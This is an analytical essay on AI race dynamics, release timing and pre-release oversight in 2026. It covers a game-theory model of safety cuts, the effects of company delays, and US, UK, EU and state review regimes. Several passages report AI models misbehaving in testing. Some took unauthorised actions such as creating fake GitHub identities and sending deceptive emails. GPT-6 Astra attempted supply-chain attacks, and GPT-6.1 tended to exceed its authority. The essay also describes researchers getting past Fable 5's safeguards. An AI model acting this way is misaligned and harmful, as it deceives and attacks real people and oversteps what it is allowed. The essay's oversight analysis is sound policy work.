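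Suppose first that neither team knows any capability, even its own, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, which is ε/2. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the team gains s × e × ε/2. But it also adds ε of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain is never larger than the loss, so both teams choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

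If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/2. Weaker teams choose lower levels because they will probably lose whatever they do, so they have less to lose by cutting safety. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the probability of disaster is 33%.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the gap between them, ∆. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must reduce its own safety below s − ∆, so its expected payoff from trying is at most s − ∆. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s is at most ∆/e, so the leader chooses s = ∆/e, or complete safety if ∆ is at least e. The probability of disaster rises to 42%.

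Suppose the two capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. A leader that knows only its own capability chooses safety of 0.75 and has a 25% chance of causing a disaster. If both teams know the gap is 0.3, the leader has to cut safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With capabilities of 1.9 and 0.4, knowing the gap instead lowers the chance of disaster from 5% to zero, because the follower can't win even if it takes no precautions.

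The formulas give quite different results for other values:

| Teams | µ | e | Risk if no capabilities are known | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk, and in this example more teams increase it. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information increases the danger, but they noted an exception. When enmity is fairly low and capability matters less to winning, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, as the third row shows. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as either, but it isn't possible for developers that test their own models every day. The zeros also depend on the chosen values. With two teams and e = 1, reducing µ from 2 to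 1.8 raises the risk under complete ignorance from zero to 10%.

The results depend on there being a single race with a single prize. In 2026, developers beaten in one launch could try again a few weeks later, so they had less reason to risk everything on it. This would change if one developer's AI became so good at building its successor that nobody else could catch up.

Capability is also fixed in the model, whereas a real release may help rivals improve. If distillation narrowed a known capability gap from 0.6 to 0.3, a leader with e = 1 would have to halve its safety to stay ahead. In this respect, a release is more dangerous than the model assumes. Safety is probably less of a competitive disadvantage than the model assumes, because an agent that follows its instructions reliably is also a better product.

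### Whether a visible agent can calm rivals

A rival that sees no new agent from the leading company may imagine a huge secret lead and take risks to catch up. A limited release could calm the rival by giving it a real agent to test. The same applies to governments, which may fear a foreign developer's secret models more than its public ones.

The race model only partly supports the argument for limited release. A known lead makes developers less willing to cut safety when it is too large for the follower to overcome. But the argument assumes that rivals will relax when they learn the lead is smaller than they feared. In the model, a small gap makes them more willing to cut safety, because they respond to their chance of winning, not to fear of an unknown opponent. A frightened government might respond differently. It might even prefer a disaster to its enemy's success, a case (enmity above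 1) that Armstrong and colleagues left out.

A limited release also can't prove that the developer has nothing better. Since METR's report of 5 November described three unreleased Anthropic models, rivals have had good reason to doubt that the company's public agents are its best. An outside inspection would be more convincing, although it might reveal methods that rivals could use. Complete secrecy is also risky, because it can damage trust and make agreements between teams harder to reach, as Armstrong and colleagues pointed out.

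### How long a lead lasts

The lead on Epoch AI's capability index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the frontier, and the UK's AI Security Institute put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Amodei thinks the leading US companies are usually within a few months of each other and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

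These figures roughly indicate what a developer could lose from a six-week delay. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed its next training run by at least that long.

| Measure of the lead | Length | Share used up by six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Median time at the top of Epoch AI's index | 7 weeks | 86% |
| Lead over open-weight models, Epoch AI | About 4 months | 35% |
| Lead over two Chinese models on cyber tasks, AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months | 20–35% |
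| Usual upper limit on the lead over Chinese models, Amodei | 6 to 12 months | 12–23% |

A company could easily lose first place by delaying this long, but the delay would use up a much smaller part of a US developer's lead over Chinese competitors. That matters because Amodei's main objection to stopping AI development altogether is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

A model can lose the lead after seven weeks even if rivals learned nothing from it. For example, if two companies each release a better model every 14 weeks, one of them seven weeks after the other, the lead will change every seven weeks. Rivals need time to train and test a model, so they must have started on many of the record-breaking models before the previous leader came out.

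Comparing release dates can also understate a developer's lead. If users' claims about Claude Mythos Preview are right, Anthropic's staff had it 15 weeks before the public could buy Fable 5. A rival that matched Fable four months after its release would then be more than seven months behind Anthropic's first internal use. The lag would be shorter if the rival had also used its model internally before releasing it.

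### The September and November launches

Several companies launched models close together in autumn 2026. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra appeared within two days of each other in early September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of the month. GPT-6 Cyber, Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon appeared between 5 and 18 November.

Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, as Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) pointed out. It scored 61 on the firm's Intelligence Index, only one point more than Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and one less than GPT-6.2 Astra. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, offered "frontier-level intelligence" for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. The independent measurements broadly support that description:

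| Model | Score on the Coding Agent Index | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 | $15.47 |

A company that gives its agents 10,000 such tasks a month would pay about $69,000 with Neon and $155,000 with Fable 5.2. This gives customers whose work resembles the test a strong reason to switch, although switching also takes time and money. Anthropic's accounts for the quarter can't appear before 2027, so it is too early to know whether its customers changed their spending.

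Google released Neon a day after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. That was too soon for Google to have trained and tested Neon in response, but it could have chosen the launch date or the price in response. Google could also have known roughly what was coming, because OpenAI had given its model to early users and large companies often buy from several developers. Bloomberg noted that OpenAI's launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market listing. The listing is a plausible motive for the date, but OpenAI had also been trying to get the model ready since September.

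Some of the clustering could be chance. The leading developers made at least ten launches or previews in the 163 days from 9 June to 18 November. If they had picked ten days at random, there would have been about a 58% chance of at least two falling on the same day or on neighbouring days. Four launches in two weeks are harder to explain by chance. But developers buy similar chips, sell to the same companies and face the same end-of-year budgets, so they could launch at around the same time without reacting to each other.

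Companies' internal schedules would show whether launches that fall close together are the result of a race. If a company moved a launch forward after learning of a rival's plans, and cut its safety tests to do so, that would be direct evidence of a race. If it had set the date months earlier, the close timing would be weak evidence.

### What waiting cost OpenAI

Anthropic had held back a model before the 2026 delays. It finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022, but Amodei continued internal safety tests instead of releasing it, partly to avoid triggering a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME reported that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but added that it was "not totally clear-cut".

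Anthropic's restraint therefore delayed the race by three months at most. The company later recovered the ground it had lost, and in March 2024 it released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable public system at the time. But for much of the time before that, it was competing with a product people already knew.

In August 2026 OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The newspaper reported in September that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) put the restart at 28 August. OpenAI still began rolling out Astra on 3 September. Mowshowitz later named competition from Astra as a possible reason for Anthropic's slower growth, so the pause evidently didn't ruin the model's commercial prospects.

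OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in late September. Bloomberg called the pause brief, but reported on 17 November that OpenAI had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access. The pause may have lasted several weeks. Any effect on the company's products may take months to appear, because OpenAI can still release models it has already trained.

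GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest commercial test. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI had planned to release it to the public in October but cancelled the release in late September. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an upgrade than planned. During that time, Google put Argon on general sale and Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

GPT-6.2 Astra still ranked first on the Intelligence Index as soon as it was released. OpenAI also claimed that it beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of multistep professional work at a fraction of the cost. By these measures, OpenAI evidently kept its technical position despite the delay. It may well have lost sales in October and early November, but it doesn't publish the accounts that would show this.

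The delay also gave OpenAI time to improve the product. GPT-6.1's tendency to exceed its authority is a problem for paying customers as well as a safety problem, and a company that releases an unreliable agent may lose customers it would have kept by waiting. So OpenAI's experience is weak evidence about delays that make a model safer without making it more useful.

### Anthropic's delay and its rivals

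On 30 November, Anthropic went further and decided to pause the general release of new frontier models and move the initial training of its next one from November to January. According to ABC News, Amodei said that no specific security incident had caused the delay, and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with the progress on safety by January. The company planned to use the time to set up computing systems that better protect its weights from theft (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

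The staff changes could slow Anthropic for longer than the six weeks. Nolan reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Anthropic may recover part of what it loses, because it is short of computing power and could use chips it had set aside for training to serve customers.

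The pause on releases helps rivals immediately if Anthropic has a better model ready to sell. The postponed training helps them only when the next model would otherwise have come out, probably months later. A fair test of how much Anthropic loses to rivals would compare its market share over both periods with what it had forecast before the decision.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite short-term losses, but said that at other times it doesn't. He also objected that its strategy encourages others to race. The company wants to stay at the frontier and show that responsible practices are possible there, so that other developers adopt them. Mowshowitz argued that it could set the same example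 from second place.

Competitors have copied some of Anthropic's less burdensome safety measures. TIME reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed it in publishing policies that tie stronger safeguards to more capable models. When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September and promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, Altman quickly promised the same. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, although Berkowitz noted that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres (*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that Amodei's essay pointed towards "the right path forward".

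Getting rivals to match a delay is much harder. Berkowitz doubted that companies would hold back without knowing that their competitors would do the same, because so much money is at stake. In the ten weeks after Amodei's September essay, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released some of their strongest models. These releases don't prove that anyone broke a promise, because Amodei had defined pacing as taking enough time for safety work and outside checks, which is compatible with frequent releases.

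Others questioned his motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said the September essay made the case for concentrating power in Anthropic's hands. A slowdown that applied to everyone would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. The criticism fits the September proposals better than it fits the November delay, which applied only to Anthropic and gave rivals a chance to catch up.

### The rise in Anthropic's shares

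On the day Anthropic announced its delay, its shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45. They had been up about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan. A fall would have been more likely if investors had thought the delay would seriously damage the company, but several other things happened around the same time that may also have affected the price.

*ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares had risen by about 11% on the previous trading day. MSCI was about to add Anthropic to one of its stock-market indexes, and funds that track such an index normally have to buy the shares. Bargain hunters may also have been buying after the price fell below the $83 at which Anthropic had sold its shares, according to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). The same article described a Reuters report that Anthropic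 had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which investors may have taken as a sign of how capable its models were.

The wider market explains only a small part of the rise. The Nasdaq index gained 1.45% that day, so a share that usually moves one and a half times as far as the market should have gained about 2.2%. That leaves almost 14 percentage points unexplained. But the shares had traded between $73.85 and $115.10 since the listing less than two weeks earlier. If their unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 8%, which is a guess based on very little data, a rise of 14 points is less than two standard deviations. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investors' site, also concluded that nobody could prove the essay caused the rally.

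The next events will be just as hard to separate. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100 index on 21 December, which should lead funds to buy more of its shares. That doesn't guarantee a higher price. SpaceX's shares fell by nearly 7% on the day it joined, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose by 7.4% that day, but the rise doesn't show whether investors expected a costly delay at Anthropic to benefit its competitors. Google both competes with Anthropic and invests in it, so Alphabet's shareholders could gain either from weaker competition or from a more valuable stake.

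## What testers, regulators and governments can examine at each stage

Outside testers and governments see the most of a new agent in the weeks before its release and very little while only the developer's staff use it. They have even less power to stop an agent than to examine it. Anthropic chose to delay its models in November 2026 without an order from any regulator. In the clearest case of a government forcing a leading model off the market, the US government acted three days after the model went on general sale.

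### Who sees the agent and who can stop it

During internal use, outsiders see what the developer chooses to show them. METR's 11-week review of Anthropic is one of the fullest examples of such access, and Anthropic could still redact the report. METR could publish a warning, but only Anthropic could decide to stop using a model.

Outside testing usually begins when a model is almost finished. The main civilian tester in the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. The companies take part voluntarily. The UK's AI Security Institute and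 several private organisations do similar work.

A developer can give testers a model with its filters on, which shows what an ordinary customer could do, or with them off, which shows what a thief or successful jailbreaker could do but makes testing more dangerous. In July the AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off key cyber filters. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The institute traced the actions to a few connected behaviours and began adding network controls and live monitoring.

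Customers in a restricted preview use the agent on their own systems, so they may find problems that a standard test misses. They can complain to the developer or stop using the agent, but they have no say in when it goes on general sale. After that, anyone can test it, though usually only with its filters on.

| Stage | Who can examine the agent | Access | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff; outside reviewers by invitation | Staff use the model itself; reviewers see selected data and interview staff | The developer |
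| Outside testing | CAISI, the AI Security Institute, private testers | A nearly finished model, sometimes with filters off | The developer, possibly at a government's request |
| Restricted preview | Chosen customers and government bodies | A working model, usually with some filters | The developer; the US government through export controls |
| General release | Any user | The filtered product | The developer; the US government through export controls; the European Commission within the EU |

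### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an order on voluntary government review of frontier AI models on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign a similar one on 21 May but withdrew it because he feared it would hurt US competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A leaked draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. NDTV described the 30 days in the final order as a compromise with the technology companies, and said that concern about Mythos Preview had prompted the order.

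The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a review:

1. Officials develop classified tests of hacking ability and choose the score that makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.
2. A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
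3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" for early access.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the other trusted partners, although news reports often described them as coming before public release. A developer that used all 30 days and then held a 13-day preview would therefore give the government 43 days with the model before public release.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance". Agencies therefore could not use the order to demand approval of a release, but they kept their powers under other laws. The Department of Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

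### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers.

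The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable users regained access the next day. A few US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, after the government approved it on 26 June. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models.

The order didn't explain the security concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker public models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

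If that is right, the method gave attackers almost nothing new, and withdrawing Fable did little for security. But Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, and a method whose first result was harmless might still be taken further. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered them extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more of ordinary customers' harmless programming requests.

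Before the launch, the US government, the AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, and the Amazon method wasn't universal either. The developer and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious a narrower failure was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easy they are to turn into an attack and how easy they are to discover. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the standard. A government would presumably want someone other than the model's developer to assign the scores.

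### The GPT-5.6 rollout

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the government since before the Fable order. The White House's cyber and science offices asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. Its source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

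On Wednesday 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about the model's limited initial release and discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. In a memo the next day, reported by The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

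The preview began on 26 June. The Stack relayed a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly than Altman's memo had, saying it had told the government which partners were taking part but not mentioning approval of each one. It also objected to making this process the long-term default, saying this would keep the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders.

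CAISI tested the model further during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had a "green light" for a wide launch (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)). A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

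OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Altman told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company used the 13 days to fix a serious fault, adjust a few filters or mostly reassure the government. Altman supported government testing if it was "understandable, fair and quick".

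The White House was right that OpenAI needed no licence, but OpenAI had just watched the government remove a competitor's product from the market, so refusing the request would have been obviously risky. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its own situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. If Altman's memo described the process correctly, the two situations differed less in practice than that contrast suggests.

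### A review with unpublished rules

On 4 August the White House showed companies its framework for future reviews but had no plans to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework did not clearly define either term. Open-weight models were exempt, although the government has less control over them after release than over closed models.

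Unlike the order, the framework would require the developer to limit its employees' access to a model during the review. For a developer that used the full 30 days, this restriction would last longer than Anthropic's new 14-day wait. But officials preferred to review models as close to release as possible, so employees might already have used a model for weeks or months before the review began.

*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy research group, objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Some secrecy makes sense, because a published test of hacking ability could help developers train models to do well on it, or to do badly on purpose. But that doesn't explain why the public can't know how long a review lasts or which officials conduct it.

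The secrecy may also favour large companies. Nolan reported that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and that smaller developers feared customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours limited regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". But exempt developers avoid the delay, so some smaller companies might gain from being left out.

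### What the AI Security Institute found, and when

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes some of its results, which show how early outside evidence reaches the public. Its hacking tests include 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, along with "ranges", simulated computer networks that an agent must attack through a long series of steps.

| Model | When results became public | Access at that time | Main result |
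|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Restricted preview | Clearly better than earlier models at attacks with many steps |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 April 2026 | General release | About equal to Mythos Preview on the hardest separate tasks |
| Later version of Mythos Preview | 13 May 2026 | Restricted preview | First to complete both ranges |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 8 September 2026; the institute's own report on 28 September | Rollout began on 3 September | More unauthorised attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models |

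The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave the public an independent assessment about two months before Fable 5 went on sale. It supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models, and people could use it to decide whether to fear the next public model.

The GPT-5.5 results, which Digital Today dated to 30 April, complicated the case for restricting Mythos. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 to the public. The scores don't show what GPT-5.5's safeguards would let a customer do, but they suggest that Anthropic's lead in hacking was narrower than its decision to withhold Mythos had implied.

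GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in two of ten attempts. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by that much or more about one time in six. The newer Mythos completed the second cyber range in three of ten attempts.

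Anthropic had changed the model without changing its name. By mid-May, a customer or regulator who relied on the April report would have had an outdated idea of Mythos Preview. The institute noticed the change because it had access to the newer version.

The AI Security Institute published its report on Astra on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. In simulations, Astra carried out more unauthorised supply-chain attacks than previous OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people build on, so one success can reach many victims. The main finding was already public by 8 September, because the security company Socket had discussed it in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Even so, some customers probably began using Astra before they could read about this finding.

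OpenAI also continued to explain its tests after the launch. On 9 September, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. It also clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training. The original card therefore gave customers less reason for caution than the revised version.

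A regulator could require developers to publish outside testers' results before general release, perhaps a week ahead. If a test finds a flaw that attackers could use, the tester could publish a short summary first and the details once the flaw is fixed.

### Legal duties before and after release

The EU AI Act puts most duties on developers when they place a model on the European market. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

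The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but its treatment of internal use is less clear. Its preamble suggests that a developer's own model can fall outside the rules if it serves purely internal processes, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights. An agent that helps build the next commercial model is hard to classify under that wording. A developer could also run a preview restricted to American companies before most of the European duties apply.

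Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. No American tester has a power this strong, but it is mostly useful at the end of a staged release.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, starts earlier and covers part of development. Signatories agree to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, run lighter tests at points they set in advance, and complete a full assessment before placing the model on the market. They report the results to the Commission's AI Office, though the office will often receive the main report only around the time of release.

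California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more explicit about internal use. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's emergency services office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. When they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a report on it.

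Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment under California's SB 53. Project Glasswing probably did count, because the partners were using Mythos Preview to protect their own systems. Use by a developer's own staff doesn't count, so the public might learn nothing about a specific internal model even if the state receives a summary of its risks.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes. The fine alone will hardly deter such a company, but a violation could also damage its reputation or lead to further investigation.

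New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Neither state requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. Amodei lists both laws and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported. In his view, such laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents, so that lawmakers have better evidence when they write stricter rules.

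### Whether small releases can avoid full testing

If a rule requires full testing only after a large jump in capability, and compares each model with the one before, a developer could keep making small improvements forever without a full test. Comparing each model with the last one that was fully tested avoids this, because the improvements add up and eventually trigger another test.

Anthropic's 2024 safety policy used the second method. It required a comprehensive assessment when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last model assessed that way. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment. If each new model had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the third would have about 3.4 times as much as the last assessed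 model, and the fourth about 5.1 times. The first three could therefore go without a comprehensive assessment, unless they took more than six months to appear, but the fourth would need one.

On Epoch AI's capability index, no new record between March 2023 and April 2026 beat the previous one by more than about 6.2 points. A rule that required full testing after a rise of 7 points over the previous record would therefore never have applied. If the rise had been measured from the last fully tested model instead, the rule would have applied three to five times.

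Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around periodic risk reports, which ties scrutiny less closely to jumps in capability. A fixed timetable prevents a developer from avoiding scrutiny indefinitely by increasing capability in small steps, but a model can arrive between reports, as Mythos Preview did. Anthropic also publishes system cards for individual models.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. It didn't define a material advance or say which earlier model it would use for comparison. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 could each be too small an advance to qualify, even though the two together might be large enough.

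OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 covered every frontier model that the company planned to release. It also covered agents that OpenAI used only internally if they substantially increased the highest level of capability, and minor updates to existing models if the models' abilities rose unexpectedly. Several small improvements to an internal agent could therefore escape full testing, at least until OpenAI released a model based on them.

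The June executive order avoids the problem by setting a fixed level of hacking ability. It covers every model that reaches that level, however small the improvement over the previous model. The August framework partly undoes this by adding a condition that the model be "state-of-the-art". A developer whose model is dangerous but slightly behind the best might not qualify, depending on how officials interpret the phrase.

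A full test of every small update would be very expensive. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, just for automated attacks on the safeguards of the GPT-5.6 models. A sensible rule would require a few cheap tests for each new version and a full assessment once total capability gains reached a set level or a set period had passed, whichever came first. It would also need to cover new versions that keep an old name, as the later Mythos Preview did.

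There is no good evidence that any developer has split up a release to avoid testing. Companies have many other reasons to release small improvements, and they often publish new test results with them. But the gap in the rule exists whatever their motives, because a developer could avoid the required testing by accident.

### Proposals for stronger oversight

Most proposals for closing these gaps concentrate on internal use or on the power to stop a release. Few do both.

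| Proposal | Before release | Who checks | Power to stop the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get access like that of employees | Evaluators inside the company | None by default |
| White House accord | Companies strengthen their internal controls | An outside auditor and a committee of the board | None in law |
| Amodei's proposals | Mandatory tests; a wait before a new model helps build the next | A government agency or authorised private testers | Government could block or reverse a release |
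| OpenAI's capability limits | Proof of safeguards before passing each threshold | Not specified | Not specified |

Embedded evaluators would have the best view of internal use. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit them. They can notice that staff are using a new model weeks before anyone asks for a formal test. But a company that picks its evaluators, and can redact what they write, still controls what the public learns. METR's experience at Anthropic showed how much this matters. Giving evaluators the right to publish the dates, test scores and main risks without the company's consent would help.

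Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, which is useful if the rules are good. The accord has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment and the government's displeasure, though the latter may matter a lot to a company that sells to the government. A source told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the August review also depends on developers wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", which the source said China doesn't care about.

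Amodei's June proposal would replace promises with a law requiring outside testing of every model above a certain level of training computation. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Testers would look at hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. He compared the system to US aviation safety, where the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft that doesn't meet its standards. The second part of his 30 November essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", added a mandatory wait before developers could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one.

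The June proposal would mostly close the small-steps gap for large models, because every model over the threshold would need a test whether or not it was much better than the last. It would leave a gap for models that become more capable through better software or more reasoning at the time of use. The government's power to block applies to deployment, so unless a law counted internal use as deployment, the government could learn that an internal agent was dangerous and still be unable to stop the company from using it. The later waiting rule would cover part of that gap.

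An obvious objection is that regulators may be too slow. In the same essay, Amodei complained that new drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through US and European regulation, and warned that AI could overload the agencies. An AI regulator could also struggle to keep up when developers release new versions every two or three months. Private testers might work faster, but they would need rules to stop them from competing for business by being lenient.

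Political favouritism is harder to prevent by design. Amodei wants any power to block releases limited to the four risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions. The Fable order reached his company, Anthropic, in the same week as his essay. Anthropic repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts. A law could require written reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal. These requirements would not have prevented the government from acting in June, but they would have forced it to explain its decision sooner.

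The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would move oversight to a civilian-led federal body. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, wants people to be able to see and question that oversight, rather than have it "buried inside the national security apparatus". A civilian agency could still show favouritism, though its decisions would be easier to challenge if it published them. It would also need access to the NSA's expertise, because hacking tests rely on knowledge that intelligence agencies keep secret.

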